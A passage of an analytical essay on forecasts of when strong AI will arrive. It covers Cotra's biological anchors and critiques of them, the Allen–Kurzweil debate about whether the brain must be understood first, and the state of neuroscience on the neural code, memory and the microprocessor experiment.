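| Long horizon | A brain-sized network needs if feedback takes weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems have used since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six figures are much too low.

Her lifetime figure is ten thousand times the plain calculation above. She set it higher partly because human-made devices are generally less efficient than nature's, and partly because a low figure would have implied that companies might well have had transformative AI already.

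The three horizon anchors need more explanation. Cotra took a network that does about as much work as a brain for the same amount of experience, and used scaling laws to estimate how many examples it would have to learn from. The total is then

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples.

The length of an example depends on how long it takes to find out whether a change has made the system better or worse. This is immediate when a model is learning to guess the next word, but when it is learning to run a company, it might take months to see whether a decision paid off. Cotra allowed anything from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years), and considered the length the largest uncertainty in her report.

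For the second half of the forecast, she assumed that better methods would halve the necessary computation every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. She also assumed that, from 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country. The forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2100, this implies a chance of more than one in three that transformative AI will not arrive by 2076.

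### Does the choice of anchor decide the date?

The anchors run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹, a factor of ten trillion. Yudkowsky thinks we learn nothing from a forecast built on such guesses. He argues that the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about making minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first follows a smooth graph that anyone can extend. He writes that "we know almost nothing" about the last, and that ignorance of any one of the three is enough to ruin the prediction.

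The effect of the anchor on the date is easy to work out if we assume steady growth:

years to wait = log₁₀(computation needed / computation available) / log₁₀(growth per year)

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, estimates that training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. He reports that Cotra expected "effective" computation, which counts better methods as well as more chips, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold a year. The table applies both rates to her anchors, starting from 10²³ FLOP in 2020.

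| Anchor | Reached at 3.6 times a year | Reached at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra's own dates are later because she expected growth to slow. Still, the table shows that Yudkowsky is right about the anchors, since the choice between them moves the date by 23 years at the slower rate. The growth rate matters about as much, and faster growth brings the anchors' dates closer together. At 10.7 times a year, a requirement a thousand times larger adds only about three years.

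Alexander defends Cotra's result by arguing that the extreme anchors cancel out, so it would barely have changed if she had kept only the anchor he finds most plausible, a brain with a horizon of hours to days. The average does fall close to that middle anchor, but this isn't evidence that the anchor is right. Cotra might have chosen the weights, even unintentionally, to make the answer look sensible.

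So far, AI has improved fairly smoothly with computation, as Cotra assumed, and no wholly new method has replaced the training of large networks. Alexander therefore thinks her main mistake was the growth rate she assumed. In 2023 Tom Davidson added to her model the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version in 2025, it gave 2030.

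Alexander concludes that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", but the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still expects AGI in that decade. The corrected model shows how soon computation might reach a given amount, but it doesn't test whether strong AI will appear at that point.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Cotra for using single values instead of ranges for some of the most important quantities, such as how fast methods improve. The criticism has held up well. Using single values made her spread of dates too narrow, and she gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those Alexander now considers typical.

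### How fast do the methods improve?

The largest error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra had assumed about 30% a year, but a later estimate was 200%, a tripling every year. She wrote that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model.

Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019. By 2019 the best of them could match AlexNet, a 2012 network, with 1/44 of the training computation, so efficiency had improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI. She reasoned that researchers had been able to aim directly at a simple image test, but can't aim directly at transformative AI before it exists. Her argument was reasonable, but the rate she assumed turned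 out to be much too low for language models.

Published estimates of how fast the cost of reaching a given training result falls now range from a factor of about 3 to about 60 a year. If a training run costs $100 million today, the same result would cost about $33 million a year later at the low estimate and less than $2 million at the high one.

The estimates disagree partly because they are based on different tasks. Researchers have already found most of the savings on easy or old tasks, but many remain to be found on hard ones. Alexander reports that the choice of task alone can change the apparent speed of progress by a factor of ten. The estimates also depend on network size, because some improvements save little on a small network and a great deal on a large one.

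Studies also differ in whether they examine the leading companies or those catching up. A company trying to match last year's best model may need very little computation, because it can copy published methods and train on the answers of stronger models. The company building the next leading model has nobody to copy. High estimates from studies of catching up are therefore a better guide to how quickly others could follow than to when someone will first reach strong AI.

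The result depends heavily on which estimate of progress is used. The figures below convert Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP into the amount that 2020 methods would have needed, assuming five years of steady progress.

| Algorithmic progress | Saving after five years | Equivalent in 2020 methods | Anchors passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times a year | 4 | 2 × 10²⁷ | None |
| 3 times a year | 240 | 10²⁹ | Lifetime |
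| 60 times a year | 800 million | 4 × 10³⁵ | All except long horizon and evolution |

If the highest estimated rate had applied to the most advanced models throughout those years, Grok 4 would have had ten times the compute that the medium-horizon anchor requires. Grok 4 was not strong AI, so either that rate does not apply to the most advanced models or the lower anchors are too low. The middle row fits this result more easily, but it still puts the next few anchors only a few years away.

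### Could a lack of computing power justify a wait of fifty years?

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of the biological anchors method but still finds it useful for setting limits on when strong AI will arrive. We can use those limits to test the longest forecasts.

The present growth cannot continue for long, because much of it comes from companies spending more each year, which they cannot do indefinitely. Suppose effective computation grows by a factor of 10.7 a year until 2030, and that afterward spending stays level, chip prices halve every two and a half years, and methods improve by only 30% a year, as Cotra assumed. Growth would then fall to a factor of about 1.7 a year. The long-horizon anchor would move from 2034 to about 2046, and the evolution anchor from 2037 to about 2063.

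Even under these fairly pessimistic assumptions, every anchor is reached before 2076. A shortage of computing power would delay strong AI until then only if strong AI needed about 10⁴⁴ FLOP with 2020 methods, a thousand times the estimate for all of evolution. That is conceivable, because the evolution anchor counts only what nervous systems computed, and rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating the animals' environment. Chip prices might also stop falling much sooner.

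But people who expect strong AI to take fifty to a hundred years usually think that more computation, used as companies now use it, will not produce it at any affordable scale. Few of them think the obstacle is a shortage of chips. Moravec's forecast failed because, although machines became fast enough, something else was missing. Allen thought it was an understanding of the brain.

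## Must the brain be understood before strong AI can be built?

Paul Allen co-founded Microsoft and founded two research institutes, one for brain science and one for AI. In October 2011 he and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in *MIT Technology Review*. The singularity is the point at which machines overtake human intelligence, which Kurzweil had predicted for about 2045. Wladawsky-Berger (2015), who sides with Allen and quotes the article at length, reports its closing forecast that people will still be wondering at the end of this century whether the singularity is near. That would put the singularity at least about ninety years after 2011. Most of the argument for this forecast concerns brain science.

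### The argument in steps

AI Impacts restates the article as an argument about human-level AI, which comes down to five claims:

1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. The software must come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch.
3. Scientists are unlikely to understand the brain well enough by 2045.
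4. Nobody is likely to duplicate a brain by 2045, because even a good scan is useless without knowing how the parts behave.
5. Nobody is likely to build an equivalent from scratch by 2045.

Strong AI needs only one of the three routes to succeed, so the last three claims must all hold. Suppose someone in 2011 gave each route a one-in-five chance of succeeding by 2045 and treated the routes as independent. They should then have put the chance of strong AI by that date at 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

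Allen and Greaves thought the three routes were connected. *Existential risk from AI*, an online argument map, quotes their reason: "Without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can’t create the software". This is much stronger than the second claim, which lists understanding as only one way of getting the software. If it is true, slow progress in understanding cognition delays all three routes. Otherwise, engineers could build the software from scratch while neuroscientists were still stuck, and the third and fourth claims could not be used to estimate the date.

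### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves expected understanding of the brain to advance slowly, partly because discoveries come irregularly. Their examples of such discoveries include long-term potentiation (connections between neurons stay stronger after heavy use), the columns that neurons form in the cortex, and the brain's ability to rewire itself. The other reason was the "complexity brake". As scientists look more closely at a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each advance reveals more work. Allen and Greaves accepted that this must end one day, since the brain has a finite number of neurons and obeys the laws of physics.

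Steven Novella, a neurologist, had described a similar effect a year earlier in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). When biologists read the human genome, the last tenth was no harder than the first, so better machines let them finish years ahead of schedule. In other fields, he suggested, each 1% of improvement might be ten times as hard as the one before. If researchers' tools double in power every d years, and each step takes r times as much work as the last, n steps take roughly

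years = n × d × log₂(r).

If the power of tools doubles every year, Novella's illustrative factor of ten means that the hundred steps from nothing to full understanding would take about 330 years. With a factor of two they would take 100 years, and with a factor of 1.1 only 14. Exponentially improving tools can therefore produce slow, steady progress, as Allen and Greaves thought, but the date depends on this factor, which nobody has measured for the brain.

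The number can also change. Novella's example of diminishing returns was speech recognition, whose accuracy was improving only slowly in 2010. Over the next few years researchers switched to deep neural networks and error rates fell sharply, so the old methods had been a large part of the difficulty.

AI Impacts judges that Allen and Greaves did not offer enough support for their claims about the speed of progress. Testing those claims would require comparable measures of what brain science and AI have achieved and how fast they are progressing. Knowing that progress is slow and the goal is distant does not tell us whether 2045 is too early. Kurzweil's argument had the same weakness. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, complained that Kurzweil talked of exponential growth without any measure of how much scientists know now or need to know. Myers pointed out that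 a penny in the bank also grows exponentially but won't become a million dollars in twenty years.

### Birds and aeroplanes

Allen and Greaves argued that a map of the brain would not be enough, just as a bird's complete anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight in software. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports that they said the programmer would also need to know how everything works together. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. Both points can be true, because copying a brain requires knowledge of how its parts behave but not a theory of thought.

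Robin Hanson answered that a detailed enough copy of a bird's body would certainly fly. A century ago, people found it easier to work out the principles of flight than to make such a copy, so they built aeroplanes. He does not think this means people must understand the brain in the abstract before they can copy it.

The history of flight is an even better argument for the third route. The Wright brothers had to know something about lift and control, but not how feathers grow or how a pigeon's muscles work. They tested about two hundred small wings in a wind tunnel, kept the shapes that did best, and flew in 1903, before physicists had a full theory of lift. AI companies do much the same when they train several versions of a network and keep the one with the best results.

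The comparison with flight is weaker on testing. Anyone can see whether a machine has left the ground, but experts disagree about what would show that a machine has general intelligence. A company that measures the wrong thing could make steady progress towards something other than general intelligence. But the remedy would be a better test, which may or may not come from neuroscience.

### How much of the brain's design is in the genome?

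Within about a week, Kurzweil (2011) objected in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen and Greaves cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his 2005 book, which they had apparently not read. One of those arguments is that the brain's design must be much simpler than the brain looks, because the design fits in the genome, which is small.

The calculation starts with the three billion pairs of letters in human DNA. Each pair takes two bits to record, so the genome holds six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes by Kurzweil's count. Much of it is repetition, and he estimated that compression would reduce it to about 50 million bytes. He assigned half of that to the brain and converted the 25 million bytes into about a million lines of code. His figure for the compressed genome has varied. Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT* gives 23 million bytes, while Kurzweil's *Response to ‘The Singularity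 Is Always Near’* gives 30 to 100 million. All of these numbers are far smaller than the brain's 100 trillion connections. Kurzweil concluded that the genome cannot list the connections one by one and must instead set off processes that begin with a lot of random wiring, which then organises itself.

If he is right, Allen and Greaves went too far when they wrote that evolution had precisely shaped every structure in the brain for a particular task, because the genome is too small to hold that many separate designs.

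In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, argues that the calculation rests on a mistake. He writes that a genome holds molecular tools and the conditions under which cells use them, but no wiring plan. The brain takes shape as billions of cells affect one another and respond to their surroundings, and biologists understand only a small part of this process. Myers therefore calls the genome the data and the development of the organism the program. One of his examples is RHEB, a small protein that Kurzweil's compression would reduce to about 12 bytes. RHEB activates one group of proteins involved in cell growth and inhibits another. Biologists learned this from experiments and could not have worked it out from the 12 bytes.

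Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed deriving the brain's design from the genome, and had used the genome only to set an upper limit on the design's complexity. Myers rejected that limit too. He wrote that you cannot count the transistors in an Intel chip and claim that this is all the information in the games and word processors that run on it.

Both men were partly right about the limit. A few lines of code can print a billion digits of π, and if nothing else goes in, those few lines describe all the digits completely. A small seed can therefore limit the complexity of what grows from it, which Myers denied. But other things do go into a brain:

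information in the brain ≤ genome + the egg cell and its chemistry + everything that comes in from outside.

Kurzweil tried to set aside the last term by considering only the brain before it interacts with its environment. Novella answered that no such brain exists. The visual cortex needs input from the eyes to develop, the motor system needs to work against gravity, and the language areas need exposure to language.

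A short design may also be very hard to find. There are 2 to the power of 200 million different programs that are 25 million bytes long, and knowing that one of them would grow into a brain does little to help us find it.

Kurzweil's second argument for simplicity was that the brain repeats itself. He said that the cerebellum, which helps us catch a ball, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times. In Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), he described the neocortex, the large outer part of the brain, as roughly 300 million modules of about 100 neurons each, all running the same algorithm. Myers and Novella agreed that the patterns repeat but said the copies are not interchangeable, because each has its own connections to the rest of the brain. Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year* includes a similar objection from the neuroscientist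 Christof Koch, who said that brains contain hundreds of distinct cell types and are not made of "identical LEGO blocks".

Novella agreed more with Myers than with Kurzweil. He accepted that computer models of the brain were progressing well, that some technologies improve exponentially, and that scientists would eventually build an artificial brain. But he thought Kurzweil had overestimated how far the genome limits the brain and had chosen favourable examples. He also noted that Kurzweil's prediction that scientists would reverse-engineer the brain's "basic functions" by 2030 was so vague that Kurzweil could declare success at any time. Novella would not guess a date, because nobody knew how complex the harder parts of the problem were. Researchers had made the most progress on the visual cortex, where neurons form a grid that matches the field of view, but nobody could say how a pattern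 of connections stores a word.

Kurzweil's reasoning applies rather well to machine learning, even though it failed to show that neuroscientists would soon finish their work. The code that trains a large language model can be a few thousand lines long, while the trained network may hold hundreds of billions of numbers. Nearly all the information in those numbers comes from the training text. Developers produced a very capable system from a short program and a great deal of text, without first having to understand the brain.

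### The route that AI took

Allen and Greaves thought AI researchers had been working in the wrong order. Children first learn about the world in general and then add details about particular subjects. Researchers had built systems that knew a lot about one narrow area and had hoped to combine them into something general. They wrote that such systems could not, for example, infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance.

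The developers of language models reversed the order by first training a network on text about almost everything and then training it further on tasks such as answering questions or writing programs. This is close to what Allen and Greaves said children do, but the developers did not discover it by studying children. Language models have been able to make the tightrope inference for years. In *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule*, an online discussion of the article, one reader suspected that strong AI would be close by the time a machine could do that. Strong AI has not arrived, so the example was probably easier than either side thought.

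Allen and Greaves also predicted that the third route would need many more discoveries, including "some new Nobel-quality theories". In 2024 John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks that they had done in the 1980s. Many of the necessary ideas were already in print when the article appeared, but researchers did not yet know how well those ideas would work with far more data and computing power.

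Developers have built useful language models without understanding the brain. They train a network to guess the next word of a text, a method that does not explain how people understand a sentence. After enough training, the network can translate, summarise and write code, though its developers cannot fully explain how it does these things.

Protein folding, which Myers called an unsolved first step towards simulating a brain, is a similar case. At the end of 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold program predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. It had learned from known sequences and structures, without a complete theory of how proteins fold. Myers had correctly predicted, however, that no computer would be able to derive all of an unknown protein's functions from its sequence by 2020. A full account of what proteins do in a living cell still required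 a deeper understanding.

These successes show that Allen and Greaves's strong claim is false for many abilities that most people would have called cognitive in 2011. It could still be true of the remaining abilities, since no machine can yet do all the intellectual work of a human. But anyone who defends the claim now has to say which of those abilities require brain science, and why they do when translation and programming did not.

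### What neural networks owe to the brain

The people who developed neural networks did take some ideas from biology. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron that adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. Most networks still use a version of it,

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the strengths of the connections, b shifts the threshold, and f is a simple function that decides how strongly the unit responds. The idea that learning consists of changing the connection strengths also came from theories of the brain.

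Image recognition drew on a more specific finding about the brain. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that some cells in the visual cortex of cats respond to an edge at one place in the view, and others to an edge anywhere in a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with layers of similar units in 1980, and Yann LeCun and others developed the design into the convolutional networks that later transformed computer vision.

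Some ideas passed from AI to brain science. The study of learning from rewards began with experiments on animals, and researchers in the subject later worked out how a program could learn from the difference between the reward it expected and the reward it got. In the 1990s neuroscientists noticed that certain brain cells that release dopamine signal something very like this difference, and the existing algorithm helped them understand the brain better.

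The method that trains nearly all of today's networks came from mathematics. Backpropagation works backwards from the error E in the network's answer and calculates how much each connection contributed to it. The program then changes every connection strength slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

new w = old w − (step size) × ∂E/∂w.

Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, objected in 1989 that real neurons are unlikely to learn this way, because signals would have to travel backwards along the same connections. Neuroscientists still debate whether the brain does something roughly equivalent. The transformer draws even less on biology. Its designers at Google wanted to translate text and to use chips that do many calculations at once. Their network compares every word in a passage directly with other words. They called this step "attention", a term from psychology,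 but did not model it on how people pay attention.

Neuroscience gave AI a starting point and a few valuable designs, most of them decades old and based on fairly simple facts about neurons. But Allen and Greaves had in mind a deep theory of cognition, which no AI developer has ever had.

### The case for going back to neuroscience

Some researchers believe AI research will need to draw more on neuroscience. In 2023 Anthony Zador and a large group of colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, called for more research that combines the two fields. They pointed out that animals move and cope with an unpredictable world far better than machines do, and proposed testing artificial animals by comparing them with real ones.

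Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel at the end of 2025 that AI researchers have paid too little attention to what the brain trains itself to do. A language model mostly learns from one simple objective, predicting the next word. Evolution may have given the brain many objectives, which tell a child what to attend to and care about at different ages. This could help explain how people learn so much from so little experience. The idea also fits the genome argument, because a small genome can't hold an adult's knowledge but might hold a detailed set of goals and rewards. If he is right, neuroscientists could find those objectives by studying the brain's wiring and cell types, and engineers could use them in AI systems.

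This is a good reason to fund neuroscience, but a weaker reason to expect a long wait. People learn from far less text than language models do, and on far less power, but a machine can learn inefficiently and still succeed, just as an aeroplane can cross the Atlantic while using much more energy than a goose. If better objectives prove essential, engineers might find them by experiment. Sutton's "bitter lesson" suggests that they often will, and Hinton suspects that language models may already learn better than brains do.

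Sutton's examples, however, are all problems that computers eventually solved, so they cannot show that the same approach will solve the rest. Some kinds of work may require learning from very little experience, such as a new job where there are no past examples and mistakes have serious consequences. More computation may not make up for lacking this ability, and the brain is the only working example of a system that learns well from so little.

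Slow progress in brain science supports an estimate of fifty to a hundred years only if strong AI requires some fact about the brain that engineers cannot find in any other way. Marblestone has suggested where such a fact might lie, but nobody has shown that strong AI depends on it.

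## How far is neuroscience from explaining human cognition?

Neuroscientists know in great detail how a single nerve cell sends a signal, but nobody can yet explain how a group of cells composes a sentence. Some researchers have said that explaining the brain will take another century or more, and others doubt that anyone ever will, though they don't all mean the same thing by "explain".

### What an explanation has to contain

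The British neuroscientist David Marr, with Tomaso Poggio, distinguished three levels at which people can understand a brain or a computer. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) summarises them as the problem the system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Marr thought studying the parts alone would fail. Pocket's *How brain scientists forgot that brains have owners* quotes his remark that it would be like trying to understand a bird's flight by studying only its feathers.

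A fruit fly keeps track of which way it is facing, even in the dark, and researchers can explain much of this ability at all three levels. The problem is to add up the fly's turns:

current heading = starting heading + turn₁ + turn₂ + … + turnₙ.

The procedure needs a ring of cells, each standing for one direction. The cells for the current heading are active, and when the fly turns, the active patch moves round the ring by a matching angle. Landmarks correct the errors that build up. The cells form a physical ring in the middle of the fly's brain. Two other groups of cells connect back to the ring slightly off-centre, one clockwise and the other anticlockwise. During a turn, one group fires more than the other and pushes the patch round. Knowable Magazine's *Mapping the brain to understand the mind* reports that researchers who examined this region's wiring in 2021 found new types of neuron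 and showed how the connections could do the calculations a fly needs to navigate.

When a person adds 27 and 48 in her head, the problem is clear, and psychologists know a good deal about the procedure from how long people take and what mistakes they make. Brain scans show which regions are more active during arithmetic. But nobody can point to the cells that hold the carried 1 or show how the brain adds it to the next column.

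### What neuroscientists say about the distance

Scientific American's *Do Big New Brain Projects Make Sense When We Don't Even Know the "Neural Code"?*, a blog post by the journalist John Horgan from about 2013, recalls a 1998 interview with Torsten Wiesel, who won a Nobel Prize in 1981 for his work on vision. Wiesel said scientists would need "at least a century, maybe even a millennium" to understand the brain, which means 2098 at the earliest. He gave no calculation. He was complaining about the US government's "Decade of the Brain", which he considered foolish, so he may have cared more about criticizing the slogan than about the number.

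In *Neural Science*, Albright, Jessell and colleagues (2000) were more hopeful. They listed questions that had remained "completely mysterious", such as how we recognise a face, how we picture it later with our eyes closed, and what happens in the brain when we decide to act. But they had no doubt that the new century would bring progress in understanding cognition, and thought it might bring a single theory of mental processes.

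Around the end of 2024, the physicist Sean Carroll asked Jeff Lichtman, who maps brain wiring at Harvard, whether neuroscience was getting closer to understanding what goes on in the brain. Lichtman answered "No" and compared the field to a climber three feet up Mount Everest, which is infinitely more than nothing but still very far from the top.

Lichtman also doubts that a complete understanding of the brain is possible. He had already said no in early 2020, when a writer for the magazine Nautilus asked whether we will ever have a holistic understanding of it. He compared the brain to New York City, which nobody suddenly "gets" because too much happens there at once. He thinks understanding something means having a short version that makes the details unnecessary, and the brain may not have one. He told Carroll that brains would have been simpler if they did.

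That last step is doubtful, because evolution doesn't reliably produce the simplest design. In a giraffe, the nerve that controls the voice box runs down the neck and back up. A short account may also be enough for some questions even if it is useless for others. An economist, for example, can explain why rents in New York are high without knowing every tenant. Lichtman himself told Knowable Magazine that he hopes scientists will eventually discover how experience changes the brain's wiring.

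In *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni finds it odd that almost every neuroscientist insists the field knows very little after more than a century of work. He asks whether they would recognise an understanding of the brain if they had one. When the goal is vague, it is easy to say the field is nowhere near it.

The statements from 2025 and 2026 are also mixed. In April 2025 a large team published the wiring and activity of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, and David Markowitz, who had managed the US government programme behind it, compared its potential to that of the Human Genome Project. Horgan's blog post had already objected to comparisons with the genome project. Biologists knew the genetic code decades before they read the whole genome, but neuroscientists have no equivalent for the brain. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026),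 a preprint, argues that standard methods can't find what neuroscientists are looking for without a theory to guide them.

### The neural code

The neural code is the set of rules by which patterns of firing stand for things such as a sound, a movement or a plan. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A cell's spikes are all about the same size, so the information has to lie in which cells fire and when.

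In the 1920s Edgar Adrian found that nerve cells for touch fire faster when something presses harder on the skin. Later researchers found this kind of signal, called a rate code, in many animals, including people. It is a crude way to send information, and Horgan compares it to talking only by humming at different pitches. In a temporal code, the exact timing of each firing, or spike, also matters. If 1 is a spike and 0 is a gap, 010101 and 100011 mean the same thing in a rate code, because each has three spikes, but may mean different things in a temporal code. Six time slots allow 7 messages in a rate code, from no spikes to six, and 2⁶ = 64 in a temporal code.

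Information may also be spread across many cells. In the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues found that many cells in a monkey's motor cortex fire most strongly when the arm moves in one particular direction, which differs from cell to cell. They could estimate the movement from the whole group:

direction ≈ r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + … + rₙdₙ,

where d is the direction a cell prefers and r is how far its firing rises above its usual rate. Francis Crick favoured a code in which many cells fire in time with one another, and other researchers have proposed that the brain's electromagnetic fields carry information. Horgan concluded that the brain might use all of these codes or none of them.

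In 2023 two teams in California reported implants that turned paralysed people's attempts to speak into text at more than 60 words a minute. Computers had learned which patterns of brain activity went with which speech sounds. That was enough to identify the words, but it didn't show how people had chosen them.

The brain may not have a single code. Horgan notes that people with artificial cochleas, which send sound to the brain as electrical signals, seem to develop new codes for the unfamiliar input. If the brain uses different codes in different places and keeps developing new ones, neuroscientists will have to work them out one by one, and no single discovery will help them as much as the genetic code helped biologists.

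### How the brain stores memories

In 2012 researchers tagged the cells that were active in a mouse's hippocampus, a region important for memory, while the mouse learned to fear a particular box. When they later put the mouse in a different box and switched on the same cells with light, it froze. Other teams have erased memories in mice and created artificial ones. So scientists can find cells that a memory depends on, but they can't tell what a mouse remembers by examining its brain.

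Most neuroscientists think the brain stores memories in synapses, the connections between neurons. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) reports that most studies support a role for synapses, but that conclusive evidence is still missing. *What is memory?* (Poo, Pignatelli and colleagues, 2016) opens by calling memory one of biology's great unsolved problems, yet claims a "clear consensus" that memories lie in particular groups of synapses.

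*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) tested that claim by surveying 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory, and the rest had contributed to a conference on computational neuroscience. Overall, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in neural connections and their strengths, rather than of molecular or smaller-scale details.

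Respondents disagreed about which features of those connections matter. Most thought that reading a memory would require measuring structures about 500 nanometres across, but not the arrangement of atoms within molecules. They didn't agree on the features in between, such as the number of receptors at a synapse or the channels that make a whole cell easier to excite. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare the problem to genetics, where three letters of DNA (a codon) specify one building block of a protein. Memory researchers don't know whether memory has an equivalent of the codon, or what it would be.

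Only 45.6% agreed that someone with enough scientific knowledge could read even one specific memory from a complete snapshot of a brain, including its molecules, and 32.1% disagreed. This is consistent with the 70.5%, because a book's ink contains its whole story, but only someone who knows the language can read it. When asked what else would be needed to read the memory, 46.5% chose recordings of changing brain activity, and 43% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states.

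Some of the evidence on how the brain stores memories is hard to fit into a simple account. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brain activity stops, and the patients keep their long-term memories, so the brain can't be storing them as continuous activity. But cold also makes mature hippocampal neurons lose their dendritic spines, the tiny outgrowths where many synapses sit. The spines return in the same places when the cells warm up. Either something else in the cell marks those places, or the exact spines matter less to memory than many people think.

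The 70.5% figure should not be taken too literally. Only 12.1% of the memory specialists and 7.3% of the conference group replied, and the question began with the statement that some neuroscientists hold the view it asked about, which may have encouraged agreement. Some who agreed added comments such as "wild speculation". Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also disclose that CryoDAO, which funds research on preserving bodies and brains, paid for the work, and that two of the three researchers work for organisations in that field. These ties are a stronger reason for caution about their questions on reading memories from preserved brains than about the question on synapses.

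### Language and reasoning

In the nineteenth century, Paul Broca showed that damage to a particular part of the brain, usually on the left, can take away a person's speech. Researchers have since used brain damage to link many regions to language, memory and decision-making. Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, warn that the standard method puts functions in the wrong places because it examines each spot in the brain separately. If strokes that damage one area nearly always damage its neighbour too, both will seem necessary for speech, even if only one is.

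Brain scans show that a network of regions, mostly on the left side, responds strongly to sentences but hardly at all to arithmetic. Some people with severe damage to this network can still do sums and solve logical puzzles, so language and reasoning must depend at least partly on different brain tissue.

That shows researchers where to look but not what happens there. To say "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", a speaker has to remember that "keys" is plural after saying "cabinet", or she will choose "is". Linguists can state the rule, but they disagree about the procedure people use to follow it, and nobody has shown which cells keep track of the plural or how they do it.

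Progress is slow partly because no other animal has human language, so researchers can't study it with the experiments they do on flies and mice. One point in a typical brain scan covers hundreds of thousands of neurons, and the signal arrives several seconds after they fire. Researchers can usually record from single human neurons only in patients who need electrodes for medical reasons, such as epilepsy. Monkeys can learn simple abstract rules, and some cells at the front of their brains fire differently depending on which rule applies. But this is still far from explaining how a person plans a holiday or finds the flaw in an argument.

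### The microprocessor experiment

Many neuroscientists hope that better recordings and more complete maps will lead to an explanation of cognition. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this hope on the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that engineers fully understand and that ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They took the idea from a joke by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik about how biologists would study a radio. As Brown (2014) retells it in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an engineer would trace the parts and draw the circuit, but a biologist would take a hundred radios, cut a transistor out of each and listen for strange noises.

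Another team had already photographed the chip, traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors and built a simulation that could run old video games. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated the games as they would an animal's behaviours. They could record every transistor at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with the cells of a human brain.

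They also knew what a good answer would look like, because engineering students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves numbers between small stores called registers and an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit is made of adders, the adders are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors.

In one test they disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still draw the first picture of each game. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. But 186 transistors were necessary for only one game. None of these is specialised for its game. Each does a small part of a simple operation, such as addition, and disabling it happened to stop only one game. A researcher who found the same pattern in brain cells might wrongly conclude that some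 of them were specialised for *Donkey Kong*.

Jonas and Kording's other methods also gave results that looked like findings about real brains.

| Method | What they found | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Groups that store data, reverse signals or control registers | The groups don't show how the chip computes, and it has only one physical type of transistor |
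| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness | None of the five they examined is directly related to brightness |
| Looking for patterns across 64 transistors | Weak links between pairs, but strong patterns across the group | Parts that interact in a very simple way produced these patterns |
| Averaging the activity in each area | Rhythms that differed from area to area | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
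| Testing whether past activity in one area helps to predict another's (Granger causality) | Some true influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | In *Pitfall* they missed the influence in the other direction, and in *Donkey Kong* they found a false link between two parts of the decoder |
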